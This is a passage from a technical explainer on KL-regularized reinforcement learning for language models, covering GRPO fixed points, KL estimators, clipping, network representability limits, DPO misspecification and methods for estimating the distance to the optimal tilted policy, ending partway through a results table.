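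The remaining combination, K3 in the reward, is the worst. Its average gradient is that of KL(π_θ‖π₀) *minus* KL(π₀‖π_θ), so training pushes the second term, the forward KL, up. The forward KL becomes infinite when the policy assigns zero probability to a response that π₀ can produce, so the implied objective has no maximum. Suppose B's probability has fallen from 0.09 to 0.001. Whenever the policy samples B, K1 in the reward gives it a bonus of 4.5β, which helps it recover, while K3 in the reward gives it a penalty of 84.5β, which makes it rarer still.

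### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyze the combination of this penalty with GRPO's normalized rewards. They ignore clipping and treat each response as a single choice. They look for stationary policies, each of which maximizes GRPO's objective on training data it generated itself.

Let A(y) be the average advantage that response y receives in a group sampled from the policy. In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the gap between the rewards, so the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap. In a very large group, A(y) = (r(y) − r̄)/σ, where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. In both cases, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the advantages, so the effect of β in GRPO doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

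Setting the average update to zero gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{1-A(y)/\beta}.$$

This factor is close to exp(A/β) when A/β is small, but it grows without limit as A/β approaches 1. Since A depends on π, one still has to solve the equation.

For a question with one right and one wrong answer, Vojnovic and Yun solve it in closed form. Let p₀ and p be the probabilities of the right answer under π₀ and under the stationary policy. In a very large group, a right answer has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), so the condition becomes β(p − p₀) = √(p(1−p)), and

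$$p=\frac{1+2\beta^2p_0+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2p_0(1-p_0)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}.$$

This is never below 1/(1 + β²), however small p₀ is, provided it isn't zero. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, the minimum is 99.8%. If π₀ gives the right answer a probability of 10⁻¹², π\* at the same β gives it only 6.7%. (A real run would have to sample the answer before any of this could matter.)

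The fixed point becomes π₀·exp(r/β) if the penalty uses the gradient of KL(π_θ‖π₀) and the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, no longer divided by σ. A small discrepancy remains because the group mean includes the response itself, which shrinks the average advantage by a factor of 1 − 1/G in groups of G. In groups of eight, this is equivalent to making β 14% larger. Using the mean of the other responses removes this effect.

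The table gives the resulting success rates for each combination at β = 0.5, with rewards of 0 and 1 and very large groups.

| Advantage | Penalty | p₀ = 50% | p₀ = 10% | p₀ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus mean | KL(π_θ‖π₀), giving π\* | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| Reward minus mean | K3 in the loss | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Divided by σ as well | KL(π_θ‖π₀) | 100% | 100% | 38% or 100% |
| Divided by σ as well | K3 in the loss (GRPO) | 95% | 84% | 80% |

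The differences are largest on hard questions, where the success rate at GRPO's fixed point is more than ten times the rate under π\*. This may be an improvement for a developer who wants correct answers, but it means they can't infer the strength of the regularization from β and the formula for π\*.

In every row, the factor multiplying π₀ depends only on the response's reward, so equally rewarded responses keep their original proportions. The diagnostic based on equal rewards therefore still works for GRPO.

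### A penalty weight that depends on the policy

Dividing the reward by σ changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying β by σ. With rewards of 0 and 1, σ = √(p(1−p)), so the effective penalty weight is

$$\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The effective penalty weight is 0.5β when the policy is right half the time, and about 0.1β when it is right 99% or 1% of the time. Each question therefore has its own weight, which changes as the policy improves. With the direct penalty KL(π_θ‖π₀), each training step moves the policy towards the tilt of π₀ for the current weight, but also changes the weight and therefore the target. Once the policy is right more than half the time, further improvement lowers the weight, which raises the optimal success rate.

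A fixed point has to satisfy

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}=\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Vojnovic and Yun show that for small β this has no solution, and the policy moves towards certainty. For large enough β there are two solutions. In the third row of the table, where p₀ = 1% and β = 0.5, the solutions are about 38% and 91%. Each is optimal if σ stays at its current value, but only the lower one attracts the policy. Small exact-gradient steps raise p if it is below 38%, lower it if it is between 38% and 91%, and raise it towards 100% if it is above 91%.

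A run that starts from π₀ therefore stops at a success rate of 38%. A run that starts from a checkpoint at 95%, perhaps after an earlier stage of training, goes to 100%, even though π₀, r and β are the same. This calculation has no sampling noise, so the dependence on the starting point comes entirely from the update rule.

The size of each round can also affect where the policy ends up. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies a version of GRPO in which every round fully optimizes the penalized objective with σ held at its value from the previous round. In the same example, a policy that starts at a 1% success rate has a σ of about 0.1 and an effective weight of about 0.05. The first round therefore multiplies the odds of success by about e²⁰, which raises the success rate to 99.99998%, and it stays there. With small steps, the same policy would have stopped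 at 38%.

Mroueh proves that every fixed point of this process has a higher success rate than π₀. He proves convergence only when the process starts close enough to a suitable fixed point. He also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rates on individual questions followed three patterns that also occur in the theory: some rose quickly to 100%, some oscillated, and those that started at zero hardly moved.

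The average distance from the predicted fixed points fell and then levelled off. At β = 0.1, each round of the idealized process multiplies the odds under π₀ by at least e²⁰, so in theory success is nearly certain on any question the starting model solved even once in 50 tries. But the theory applies to training questions, and Mroueh measured success on test questions. I would therefore treat the resemblance as suggestive, not as a test of the fixed-point formula.

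### The four configurations in practice

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all four combinations of estimator and placement, using 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They computed each response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the other four responses to the same prompt from its own reward. They did not divide by σ, so the experiments isolate the effect of the penalty.

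| Configuration | Penalty that the average update applies | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π_θ‖π₀) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π_θ‖π₀) minus a forward-KL term | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

The results agree well with the derivations. When Qwen trained stably with K1 in the loss, it performed about as well as with no penalty. Shah and colleagues attribute the instability in other runs to the noise that the K1 term adds.

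They then compared the two stable configurations on the mathematics benchmarks MATH500 and MATH², and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. After 250 steps at β = 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6.21% higher on mathematics and 19.06% higher on science with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. These gains are relative, so 19% could mean a rise from 50% to about 60% correct.

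Another experiment placed K3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the product rule. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, Qwen scored higher on every evaluation this way than with K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and K3 in both places did best on science. The wrong gradient, not K3 itself, therefore probably caused the lower scores with K3 in the loss alone.

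It is less clear why following the right gradient helps. Lower values of β gave better scores in both stable configurations, and on a code-reasoning task Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best with no penalty. K1 in the reward may therefore do better partly because its penalty interferes less with learning at the same β. Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model in forward KL, while K1 in the reward produced lower entropy, but neither difference explained the scores. They didn't measure the distance from π\*, and higher accuracy doesn't show that a policy is closer to it.

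The same two configurations remained stable when the training samples came from out-of-date policies. In these runs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at three levels of delay. Training was unstable with the other two configurations and with no penalty.

### Correcting the gradient for older samples

Training often takes several gradient steps on one batch, so π_θ moves away from π_old, the policy that generated the batch. Multiplying each sample's contribution by the importance weight w = π_θ(y)/π_old(y) corrects for this by turning an average over π_old into an average over π_θ. GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the penalty. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify the omission and multiply K3 by w in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. Vojnovic and Yun propose the same change to obtain the direct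 KL penalty.

The weight matters even on the first step, when π_old and π_θ are identical and w = 1. The gradient of w is then ∇log π_θ, so differentiating w·K3 gives

$$(x-1-\log x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta+(1-x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta=-\log x\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

The weight adds the missing term of the product rule. For each sample, the gradient then equals the one from placing K1 in the reward, so the corrected K3 loses the variance advantage that motivated its use.

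DeepSeek has since added the importance weight to K3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that this change removes systematic errors and makes convergence more stable. The old version caused the most trouble for tokens that had become much less likely than under the reference model. If a token is 1,000 times less likely, the old version multiplies its gradient by 999, while the corrected version multiplies it by log 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

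This correction works token by token, so it still doesn't give the full gradient for a complete response. Tang and Munos point out that a separate loss for each token ignores how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. In the version of the running example where B and C share a first word, with β = 0.5, the fixed point under the full penalty gives that word a probability of 0.574 and C a probability of 0.26. With separate token penalties, the update for the shared word includes the expected reward of 1.45 after it, but not the later KL penalty of 0.20 needed to obtain that reward. The probabilities therefore converge to 0.669 for the shared word and 0.30 for C.

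Multiplying each token's gradient by the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards corrects this. Putting K1 in the reward has the same effect, as long as the algorithm sums later rewards without discounting them.

Zhang and colleagues tested their gradients on competition mathematics. With a context of 8,000 tokens, their best result on the AIME 2025 problems was 52.1%, compared with 40.6% for GRPO and 47.4% for DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty. DAPO is the fairer baseline because their method also used its prompt filtering and wider clipping range. Versions with a forward-KL penalty also did well and had the highest score on AIME 2024, so the results don't show that the direction of KL that leads to π\* works better.

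The method also resets the reference model to the current policy at intervals. The reported accuracy figures are evidence that the method trains well, but each reset changes the target, so the run as a whole has no fixed π\* to converge to.

### What clipping changes

The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO takes effect only when an importance weight leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. At a stationary policy, π_old and π_θ are equal and every weight is 1, so clipping is inactive. Vojnovic and Yun can therefore ignore it when locating fixed points, and they note that it also has no effect when training steps are small enough. Clipping can still influence which fixed point a run reaches. In the example with solutions at 38% and 91%, fully optimizing the first round took the policy from 1% to nearly 100%. If clipping held each round's increase to about 20%, the policy would rise gradually and settle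 at 38%. That estimate treats clipping as a firm limit, which it isn't, and Mroueh leaves the analysis of the clipped objective open.

The exact weight for a token is the product of the ratios for all tokens up to that point, which can become very large in long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* explains that GRPO uses only the token's own ratio, which greatly reduces the variance but biases the gradient. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) argues that large training runs often move far enough from π_old for clipping to become a central part of the method. In such runs, fixed points calculated without clipping are a less reliable guide to the result.

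Some implementations also clip the log ratio inside the KL penalty so that a few extreme responses can't dominate the estimate. This changes the objective. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound on the resulting error and note that it need not shrink as the number of samples grows. In the A, B, C example at β = 0.5, J is 0.37 for π\* and −0.30 for "always C". If the log ratio is clipped at 2 in either direction, the scores become 0.54 for π\* and 1.00 for "always C", because raising C's probability beyond about 7% no longer increases the penalty per response. The collapsed policy that the penalty was meant to prevent now scores higher than π\*. Tang and colleagues recommend raising the threshold as the number of samples grows, since extreme values distort the estimate less in a larger sample.

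## What happens when the network cannot represent or find the target?

The earlier results about routes and fixed points assumed a table with one adjustable number per response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²³⁰⁰ responses of 500 tokens, so no network can set each probability separately. Each weight also affects the probabilities of many responses. The best policy a network can represent may therefore differ from π\*, and training may not find even that policy.

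### Two cities and two weights

Suppose the prompt is to name a large American city with a two-word name. π₀ picks the first word, New or Los, and the second, York or Angeles, by independent coin flips. The reward is 1.2 for New York, 1 for Los Angeles, and 0 for the mixed names (New Angeles and Los York). At β = 0.25, π\* gives New York a probability of 68.2%, Los Angeles 30.7%, and the two mixed names combined 1.1%.

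Now suppose the network has only two weights, the log odds of New over Los and the log odds of York over Angeles. It can represent π₀ by setting both weights to zero, but it can't represent π\* because its second word can't depend on its first. (Real language models do condition each word on the earlier ones, but they have to approximate more complicated dependencies.)

As a function of the distribution, J is concave. The average reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL penalty is convex, so mixing two distributions never gives a lower J than the average of their two scores. A concave function can't have separate peaks of different heights. As a function of the network's two weights, however, J has two peaks:

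| Policy | New York | Los Angeles | Mixed names | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π\* | 68.2% | 30.7% | 1.1% | 0.949 |
| Higher peak | 98.2% | 0.01% | 1.7% | 0.858 |
| Lower peak | 0.05% | 95.7% | 4.2% | 0.663 |

Averaging the response probabilities of the two peaks gives a distribution with J = 0.929, better than either peak. Averaging their weights instead gives J = 0.587, worse than either, because the resulting network often produces mixed names.

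Unlike a full table, the small network can also settle at the lower peak. Exact gradients starting from π₀ lead to New York, which has the higher reward. But if chance in the early batches pushes the probabilities of New and York below about 42%, exact gradients from then on lead to Los Angeles, and the penalty never corrects this. Two runs with the same π₀, r and β can therefore converge to opposite answers.

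### Prompts that share weights

The closed form treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose the log odds of a cautious answer are w₁ if the prompt is about medicine, plus w₂ if it is in English. If every training prompt is an English question about medicine, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects J. When the target log odds are 2, which means 88% cautious answers, all of these weights match π\* on the training prompts:

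| w₁, w₂ | Cautious on English medical prompts | Cautious on French medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1, 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0, 2 | 88% | 50% |

The uniqueness of π\* does not determine which of these networks training will produce. Gradient steps from zero change both weights equally and end at (1, 1), but a different starting point or optimizer could lead to different weights. This is a simple version of the ambiguity that Hubinger and colleagues describe, where several conditions fit the same feedback.

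Because prompts share weights, an update for one prompt can also change the answers to others. A gradient step that raises the log odds of caution by 0.1 on English medical questions adds 0.05 to each weight, so it also makes the model slightly more cautious on English football questions. Adding football questions to the training set can correct this, but two weights can't satisfy every combination of targets. For example, no choice of w₁ and w₂ gives log odds of 2 on French medical, English football and English medical questions at the same time.

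If the network cannot represent π\*, it has to trade off performance on some prompts against performance on others, so the best policy it can represent depends partly on how often each kind of prompt appears in training. Prompt frequencies don't affect π\* itself, because an unrestricted policy can be optimal for every prompt at once.

### A target that compact networks cannot reach

Results from complexity theory suggest that for some rewards, the network size needed to get close to π\* would grow too fast to be practical.

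Suppose each prompt is a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, such as "(a or not b) and (b or c)". π₀ chooses each variable's value by a coin flip. The reward is 1 if the values make the formula true and 0 otherwise. A computer can check this quickly, but finding values that make the formula true seems much harder. This problem, called SAT, is among the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

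If β = 1/(n·log 2), then exp(1/β) = 2ⁿ. When k of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy the formula, they have a total weight of k, and all the others together have a total weight below 1. If the formula is satisfiable, a sample from π\* therefore satisfies it at least half the time, and the chance that twenty independent samples all fail is less than one in a million. A network that sampled quickly from π\* would thus solve SAT quickly. The required penalty weight β isn't unusually small, since 0.001 is low enough for formulas with up to 1,442 variables.

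The conclusion depends on the unproven assumption that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits, written NP ⊄ P/poly. If networks whose size and running time grow polynomially in n could sample from π\* for every formula, every NP problem would have such circuits. This holds even if each n has its own network, with weights found by any means. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but complexity theorists widely believe it because, if it were false, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, and they think its classes are distinct.

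Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result about single tokens in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, under this assumption. They convert any formula into a second one that is always true when every variable is false. The second formula also has solutions that start with "true", but only if the original is satisfiable. A model that gives all solutions equal probability can therefore produce "true" as its first token only if the original is satisfiable. Adding free variables makes the probability of that token differ by a large factor between the two cases, so even a rough approximation of it would solve SAT.

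Settling for an approximation of π\* therefore doesn't solve the problem. If β is half the value above, the maximum of J for a satisfiable formula is at least 0.5, but on some formulas a compact network's success rate, and therefore its J, would be very close to zero. More training data or computation wouldn't help, because no network of that size has suitable weights.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, assuming only that P ≠ NP. They consider one fixed program for all lengths and a target that keeps only the responses of π₀ that pass a test. This target is the limit of π\* for a pass-or-fail reward as β goes to zero. In their proof, π₀ writes a formula followed by a proposed solution, and the test accepts the pair if the solution is correct. A model that matched the target exactly would have to give zero probability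 to every unsatisfiable formula before writing any solution, so one could tell from its probabilities which formulas have solutions.

Both results concern the worst case as formulas grow, so they don't show that a network can't match π\* on ordinary prompts. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most distributions that are easy to score have this problem. They also describe ways around it. An exponentially large lookup table could store all the answers, or a model could write hidden text first, choosing a solution and then writing a formula to fit it. But hidden text doesn't help when the formula is already in the prompt, unless its length can grow faster than any fixed power of n.

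Much simpler targets can also be hard to represent. Kim and colleagues consider banning a single word, such as "malaria". Removing the word from the options at each step prevents it from appearing but gives the wrong distribution, because the target also makes text that leads up to the word less likely, such as a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something. As with soft values, the right probability at each step depends on everything that might come later, and Kim and colleagues know of no way to build this into a neural language model exactly.

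Even the most probable response can be hard to find. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) constructs a model that writes random truth values for a formula's variables. The model stops if the values satisfy the formula. Otherwise, it adds a random continuation, which halves the probability of each complete failed response. The most probable response therefore contains a solution whenever one exists. When the reward is log π₀, as in Tomihari and Sato's work, π\* concentrates on this response as β approaches zero, so sampling from the target becomes as hard as solving the formula.

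### Which approximation does each method choose?

Korbak and colleagues note that π\* may lie outside the set of distributions a network can represent. Methods that share this target can then have different optima, because they measure distance from π\* differently.

By the gap identity, maximizing J minimizes KL(π_θ‖π\*) even when no choice of weights gives π\*. This divergence averages over the network's own responses, so it heavily penalizes the network for producing mixed names, which are rare under π\*, but hardly penalizes it for never answering Los Angeles. At the higher peak, the network answers Los Angeles about once in 13,000 responses.

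Supervised methods usually minimize KL(π\*‖π_θ), which averages over responses from the target. (This is a distance to π\*, unlike the forward-KL penalty, which measures distance from π₀.) Only the term −E[log π_θ], averaged over π\*, depends on the weights, so the direction that reduces the divergence fastest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_\theta}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\right].$$

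The middle expression describes training on responses from π₀ with weights proportional to exp(r/β), as Fan does. The last expression uses responses from the current policy and weights each by π\*/π_θ. This is the distributional policy gradient, the algorithm used in Generative Distributional Control. It requires an estimate of Z, but its samples become more useful as the policy approaches the target. When a test rejects most responses from π₀, Kim and colleagues find this algorithm more efficient than collecting accepted responses and fine-tuning on them, though both methods minimize the same divergence.

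In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls distribution matching strictly more general than RLHF, which he treats as a special case. He also shows that ideas from reinforcement learning can reduce the variance of distribution-matching gradients. Distribution matching is more general in that it covers more objectives, which doesn't imply that one direction of KL gives a better model.

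A third approach turns the formula for π\* into a regression. For the optimal policy, r − β·log(π\*/π₀) equals β·log Z for every response. One can therefore learn a number V alongside the network and minimize the average of ½Δ², where

$$\Delta(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-V.$$

If Δ is zero for every response, then π_θ = π\* and V = β·log Z. The samples can come from any distribution that covers all the responses, and they need no importance weights. Researchers developed this loss twice, as Trust-PCL in reinforcement learning and as relative trajectory balance in work on generative flow networks, which learn to sample in proportion to a given score. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* that the two losses differ only by a factor of β².

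The gradient of the regression loss is −β times the average of Δ·∇log π_θ. If the samples come from the current policy, the V term averages to zero, leaving −β times the gradient of J. On-policy regression therefore moves in the same direction as KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Off-policy regression can end at a different policy, because the sampling distribution determines which errors count most.

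The table shows where each method ends in the city example. For the regression, the samples come from π₀.

| Method | New York | Los Angeles | Mixed names | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy RL, higher peak | 98.2% | 0.01% | 1.7% | 0.858 |
| Minimizing KL(π\*‖π_θ) | 47.3% | 9.7% | 42.9% | 0.629 |
| Log-ratio regression | 35.8% | 16.1% | 48.1% | 0.581 |

Minimizing KL(π\*‖π_θ) makes the network match how often each word appears under the target. New is the first word 69% of the time under π\*, so the fitted network also picks New 69% of the time. It picks York equally often, but independently of the first word. The regression instead approximates each response's r/β by adding one contribution per word. New and York each get a log odds of only 0.4, because each word raises the reward in New York but lowers it in the mixed names.

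Giving the network one more weight, so that the odds of York can depend on the first word, removes the conflict. The network can then represent any distribution over the four names, so all three losses have π\* as their optimum. π\* picks New 69% of the time, follows New with York 99% of the time, and follows Los with York 2% of the time.

A strong penalty also makes the differences small. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) derive an approximate replacement for the closed form when β is large:

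$$\theta^*\approx\theta_0+\frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla\bar r,$$

where θ₀ contains the weights of π₀, ∇r̄ is the gradient of the average reward there, and F is the Fisher matrix. (If F has no inverse, a pseudoinverse replaces it.) This is a natural-gradient step of size 1/β. In the city example it gives New a log odds of 0.1/β. At β = 10, the three methods' probabilities for New are within 0.02 percentage points of each other. At β = 0.25 the approximation predicts 60%, while the higher peak of J is at 99%.

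With a restricted network, tilts also no longer add up across rounds. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) describes a family of algorithms that sample from the current policy, reweight the samples, fit the network to them, and repeat from the new policy. The family includes the cross-entropy method, which keeps only the highest-scoring fraction of each batch. With exact exponential weights and a full table, many small rounds would give the same result as one large one. For the city network, one round at β = 0.25 raises the probability of New to 69%, but very many small rounds with the same total tilt raise it to about 80%. Each fit discards the dependence between the two words, so the next round starts from a different distribution than the tilted one.

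### Correcting the approximation when sampling

The method with the highest J isn't necessarily the best starting point for further sampling. After we discard the mixed names, the network fitted with KL(π\*‖π_θ) outputs New York 83% of the time and Los Angeles 17%, compared with 69% and 31% under the filtered target. The network at the higher peak still outputs New York 99.99% of the time, because filtering can't restore an answer the network almost never produces.

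Kim and colleagues use this in a method called GUARD, which trains a network towards the filtered target and then rejects any response that fails the test. They prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g')-\log(\text{acceptance rate}),$$

where g is the filtered target and g′ is the distribution of accepted responses. Both terms on the right are non-negative, so reducing the divergence on the left limits both the error that remains after filtering and the number of rejected samples.

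In one experiment, stories with negative openings had to end positively. The original model passed 0.5% of the time, and the trained network 30.6%. The accepted stories were also about as varied as samples from the exact target. A measure of shared five-word phrases, where lower means more varied, was 0.344 for the trained network, 0.337 for the target, and 0.554 when Kim and colleagues prompted for a positive ending instead of training. The experiment suggests that a network can be a useful approximation even if it can't match the target, provided that it keeps enough probability on everything the target contains.

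Deleu and colleagues warn against blaming the training algorithm too quickly when a model misses part of its target. The paper that introduced relative trajectory balance included a test whose target assigned new weights to the 25 separate clusters of points in the starting distribution. KL-penalized reinforcement learning appeared to miss some of those clusters, but Deleu and colleagues found that its reward didn't match the intended target. After they corrected the reward, a basic policy-gradient method recovered the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance did. They also changed the method to use off-policy samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but it does show that KL-penalized learning can find several clusters.

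### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO fits the log ratios directly to human comparisons, without sampling from the policy. It starts from the usual model of preferences, in which a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Writing each reward as β·log(π\*/π₀) + β·log Z and cancelling Z turns this probability into

$$\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right).$$

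DPO replaces π\* with π_θ and chooses the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. The loss for each comparison is −log σ of the preferred response's β log(π_θ/π_ref) minus the other response's. If 73% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, the reward of y₁ is higher by about 1, so at β = 0.5 the fit makes its log ratio higher by about 2.

The derivation shows that DPO and KL-penalized RLHF have the same target, but they produce the same policy only if several conditions hold. People's choices must follow the logistic formula for some reward. The comparisons must link all the responses directly or through chains, because comparisons between A and B alone give no information about C. There must be enough labels to estimate the preference probabilities. And the network must be able to represent π\*, because otherwise substituting π_θ for π\* is not justified.

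Gopalan and colleagues study what happens when only the last condition fails. They prove that DPO then chooses, from the reward functions the network can express through its log ratios, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by a KL divergence for each pair of responses, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. These frequencies therefore help determine the final policy, whereas they wouldn't matter if the network could express the true reward and the data still identified it.

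Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, equally likely at the start. The network has one weight, θ, and gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It can therefore make the best response more likely only by making the middle one less likely. With β = 10 and unlimited comparisons, the results are:

| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
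|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.000 |
| π\*, with no restriction | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 1.067 |
| Optimum of J for this network | 35.1% | 31.6% | 33.3% | 1.018 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between best and middle | 35.0% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 1.017 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between middle and worst | 30.1% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 0.968 |

In the last row, the data correctly rank the middle response above the worst one. The network can represent this ranking only by raising θ, which also makes the best response less likely. DPO then ranks the best and middle responses in the wrong order, and the average reward falls below its starting value. This happens without label noise or optimizer failure. Poor coverage isn't the cause either, because π₀ gives each response a probability of one third.

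The optimum of J can't have a lower average reward than π₀. The network can represent π₀, whose KL penalty is zero, so any policy with a higher J must have at least as high an average reward. This guarantee applies to two-stage RLHF only if its reward model is accurate and the second stage improves J.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each training response. They restrict these numbers to changes in reward that wouldn't move the optimum of J under the large-β approximation. The numbers can then account for the preferences that the network's log ratios can't fit, so the weights end up closer to the RLHF solution.

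Before preference training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Training on a separate set of general preferences raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training comparisons came from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 46.6% and 52.0%. AuxDPO's gains over DPO are large, especially in the first case, but the comparison includes only DPO and its variants, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO reached the policy that RLHF would have found. The theory behind AuxDPO also applies only to policies close to π₀.

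Two-stage RLHF has its own approximation problem, because its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that either RLHF or DPO can do better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited. An online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, can beat both when the reward model and the policy have equivalent limitations. Shi, Song and colleagues also construct a case with finite data and a sparse true reward in which RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO to learn a useful reward.

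### When convergence is guaranteed

The strongest guarantees apply to policies stored as complete tables. With a fixed positive β, exact gradients and suitable step sizes, ordinary and natural policy gradients converge to π\* from any policy that gives every response a positive probability. For a general network, standard results on smooth functions guarantee at most that small enough gradient steps approach a point where the gradient is zero. That point can be a lower peak, as in the city example.

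Gradient descent can find the global minimum of some losses when the network is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, minus a normalizing term. The city network is one example. For any log-linear policy, KL(π\*‖π_θ) is convex in the weights. So is the DPO loss, because the normalizing term cancels in the comparison of two responses. Log-ratio regression on a fixed set of samples reduces to ordinary least squares, since V can absorb the normalizing term. However, J can still have several peaks for these policies.

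Reliably finding a global minimum is useful only if that minimum is a good policy. In the city example, the two supervised losses lead to a J of about 0.6 from any starting point, while on-policy training reaches either 0.858 or 0.663. When every pair of names is compared equally often, DPO picks New about 59% of the time, so nearly half of its responses are mixed names. Deep networks aren't log-linear in their weights, so the convexity guarantee doesn't apply to them under any of these methods.

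For DPO with finite data, Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy's J falls short of the maximum. Both bounds depend on the choice of comparisons in the same way, through a matrix that measures how precisely the labeled pairs determine the weights relevant to J. Their analysis allows smooth nonlinear scoring functions but assumes that the policy class contains π\*, that the comparisons can identify the relevant weights, and that preferences follow the logistic model. It also assumes that the trained policy minimizes the DPO loss, so it covers errors from limited data but not failure to find that minimum.

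## How close do trained models come to the target?

A trained network can miss π\* for many reasons, and there are several ways to check how close it comes. One is to estimate the shortfall in the objective, β·KL(π_θ‖π\*), which requires an estimate of Z. Another is to reweight samples from π₀ so that they follow π\*, and compare them with the trained model's responses. A third is to repeat the training with a different seed, order of stages or algorithm and compare the results, though runs that agree may still share an error.

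Repeated runs gave different results in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues and of GX-Chen and colleagues, so the runs can't all have reached their targets. These differences don't show how far any run was from π\*.

### Estimating the gap

The gap identity gives KL(π_θ‖π\*) = log Z − J(π_θ)/β. J can be estimated from samples of the trained policy, but log Z is harder to estimate. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) gives lower and upper bounds on it. The lower bound is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over K responses drawn from π₀. It is too low on average because a small sample usually misses the rare responses with the largest weights. The upper bound uses the same calculation but replaces one of the K draws with an exact sample from π\*, which makes those responses too common and the result too high on average. Both bounds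 approach log Z as K grows, and resampling partial responses can tighten them faster.

A wide gap between the bounds also indicates that the sample is too small. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of one in a million and β = 0.05, the true log Z is 6.2, but 64 draws give a lower bound of about 0 and an upper bound of about 15.8.

The paper applies these bounds to small models. In one task, a 33-million-parameter model generated stories, and the reward was the log-probability a classifier assigned to the story being toxic. In another, GPT-2 Medium generated product reviews, and the reward was the log-probability of a one-star rating. With β = 1, keeping each draw from π₀ with the classifier's probability gives exact samples from π\*. The third task was to generate 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token continuation. Sampling 25 tokens from π₀ and treating the last 10 as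 the given continuation produces an exact sample directly.

| Task | PPO, KL(π_θ‖π\*) | PPO, KL(π\*‖π_θ) | Distributional policy gradient, KL(π_θ‖π\*) | Distributional policy gradient, KL(π\*‖π_θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
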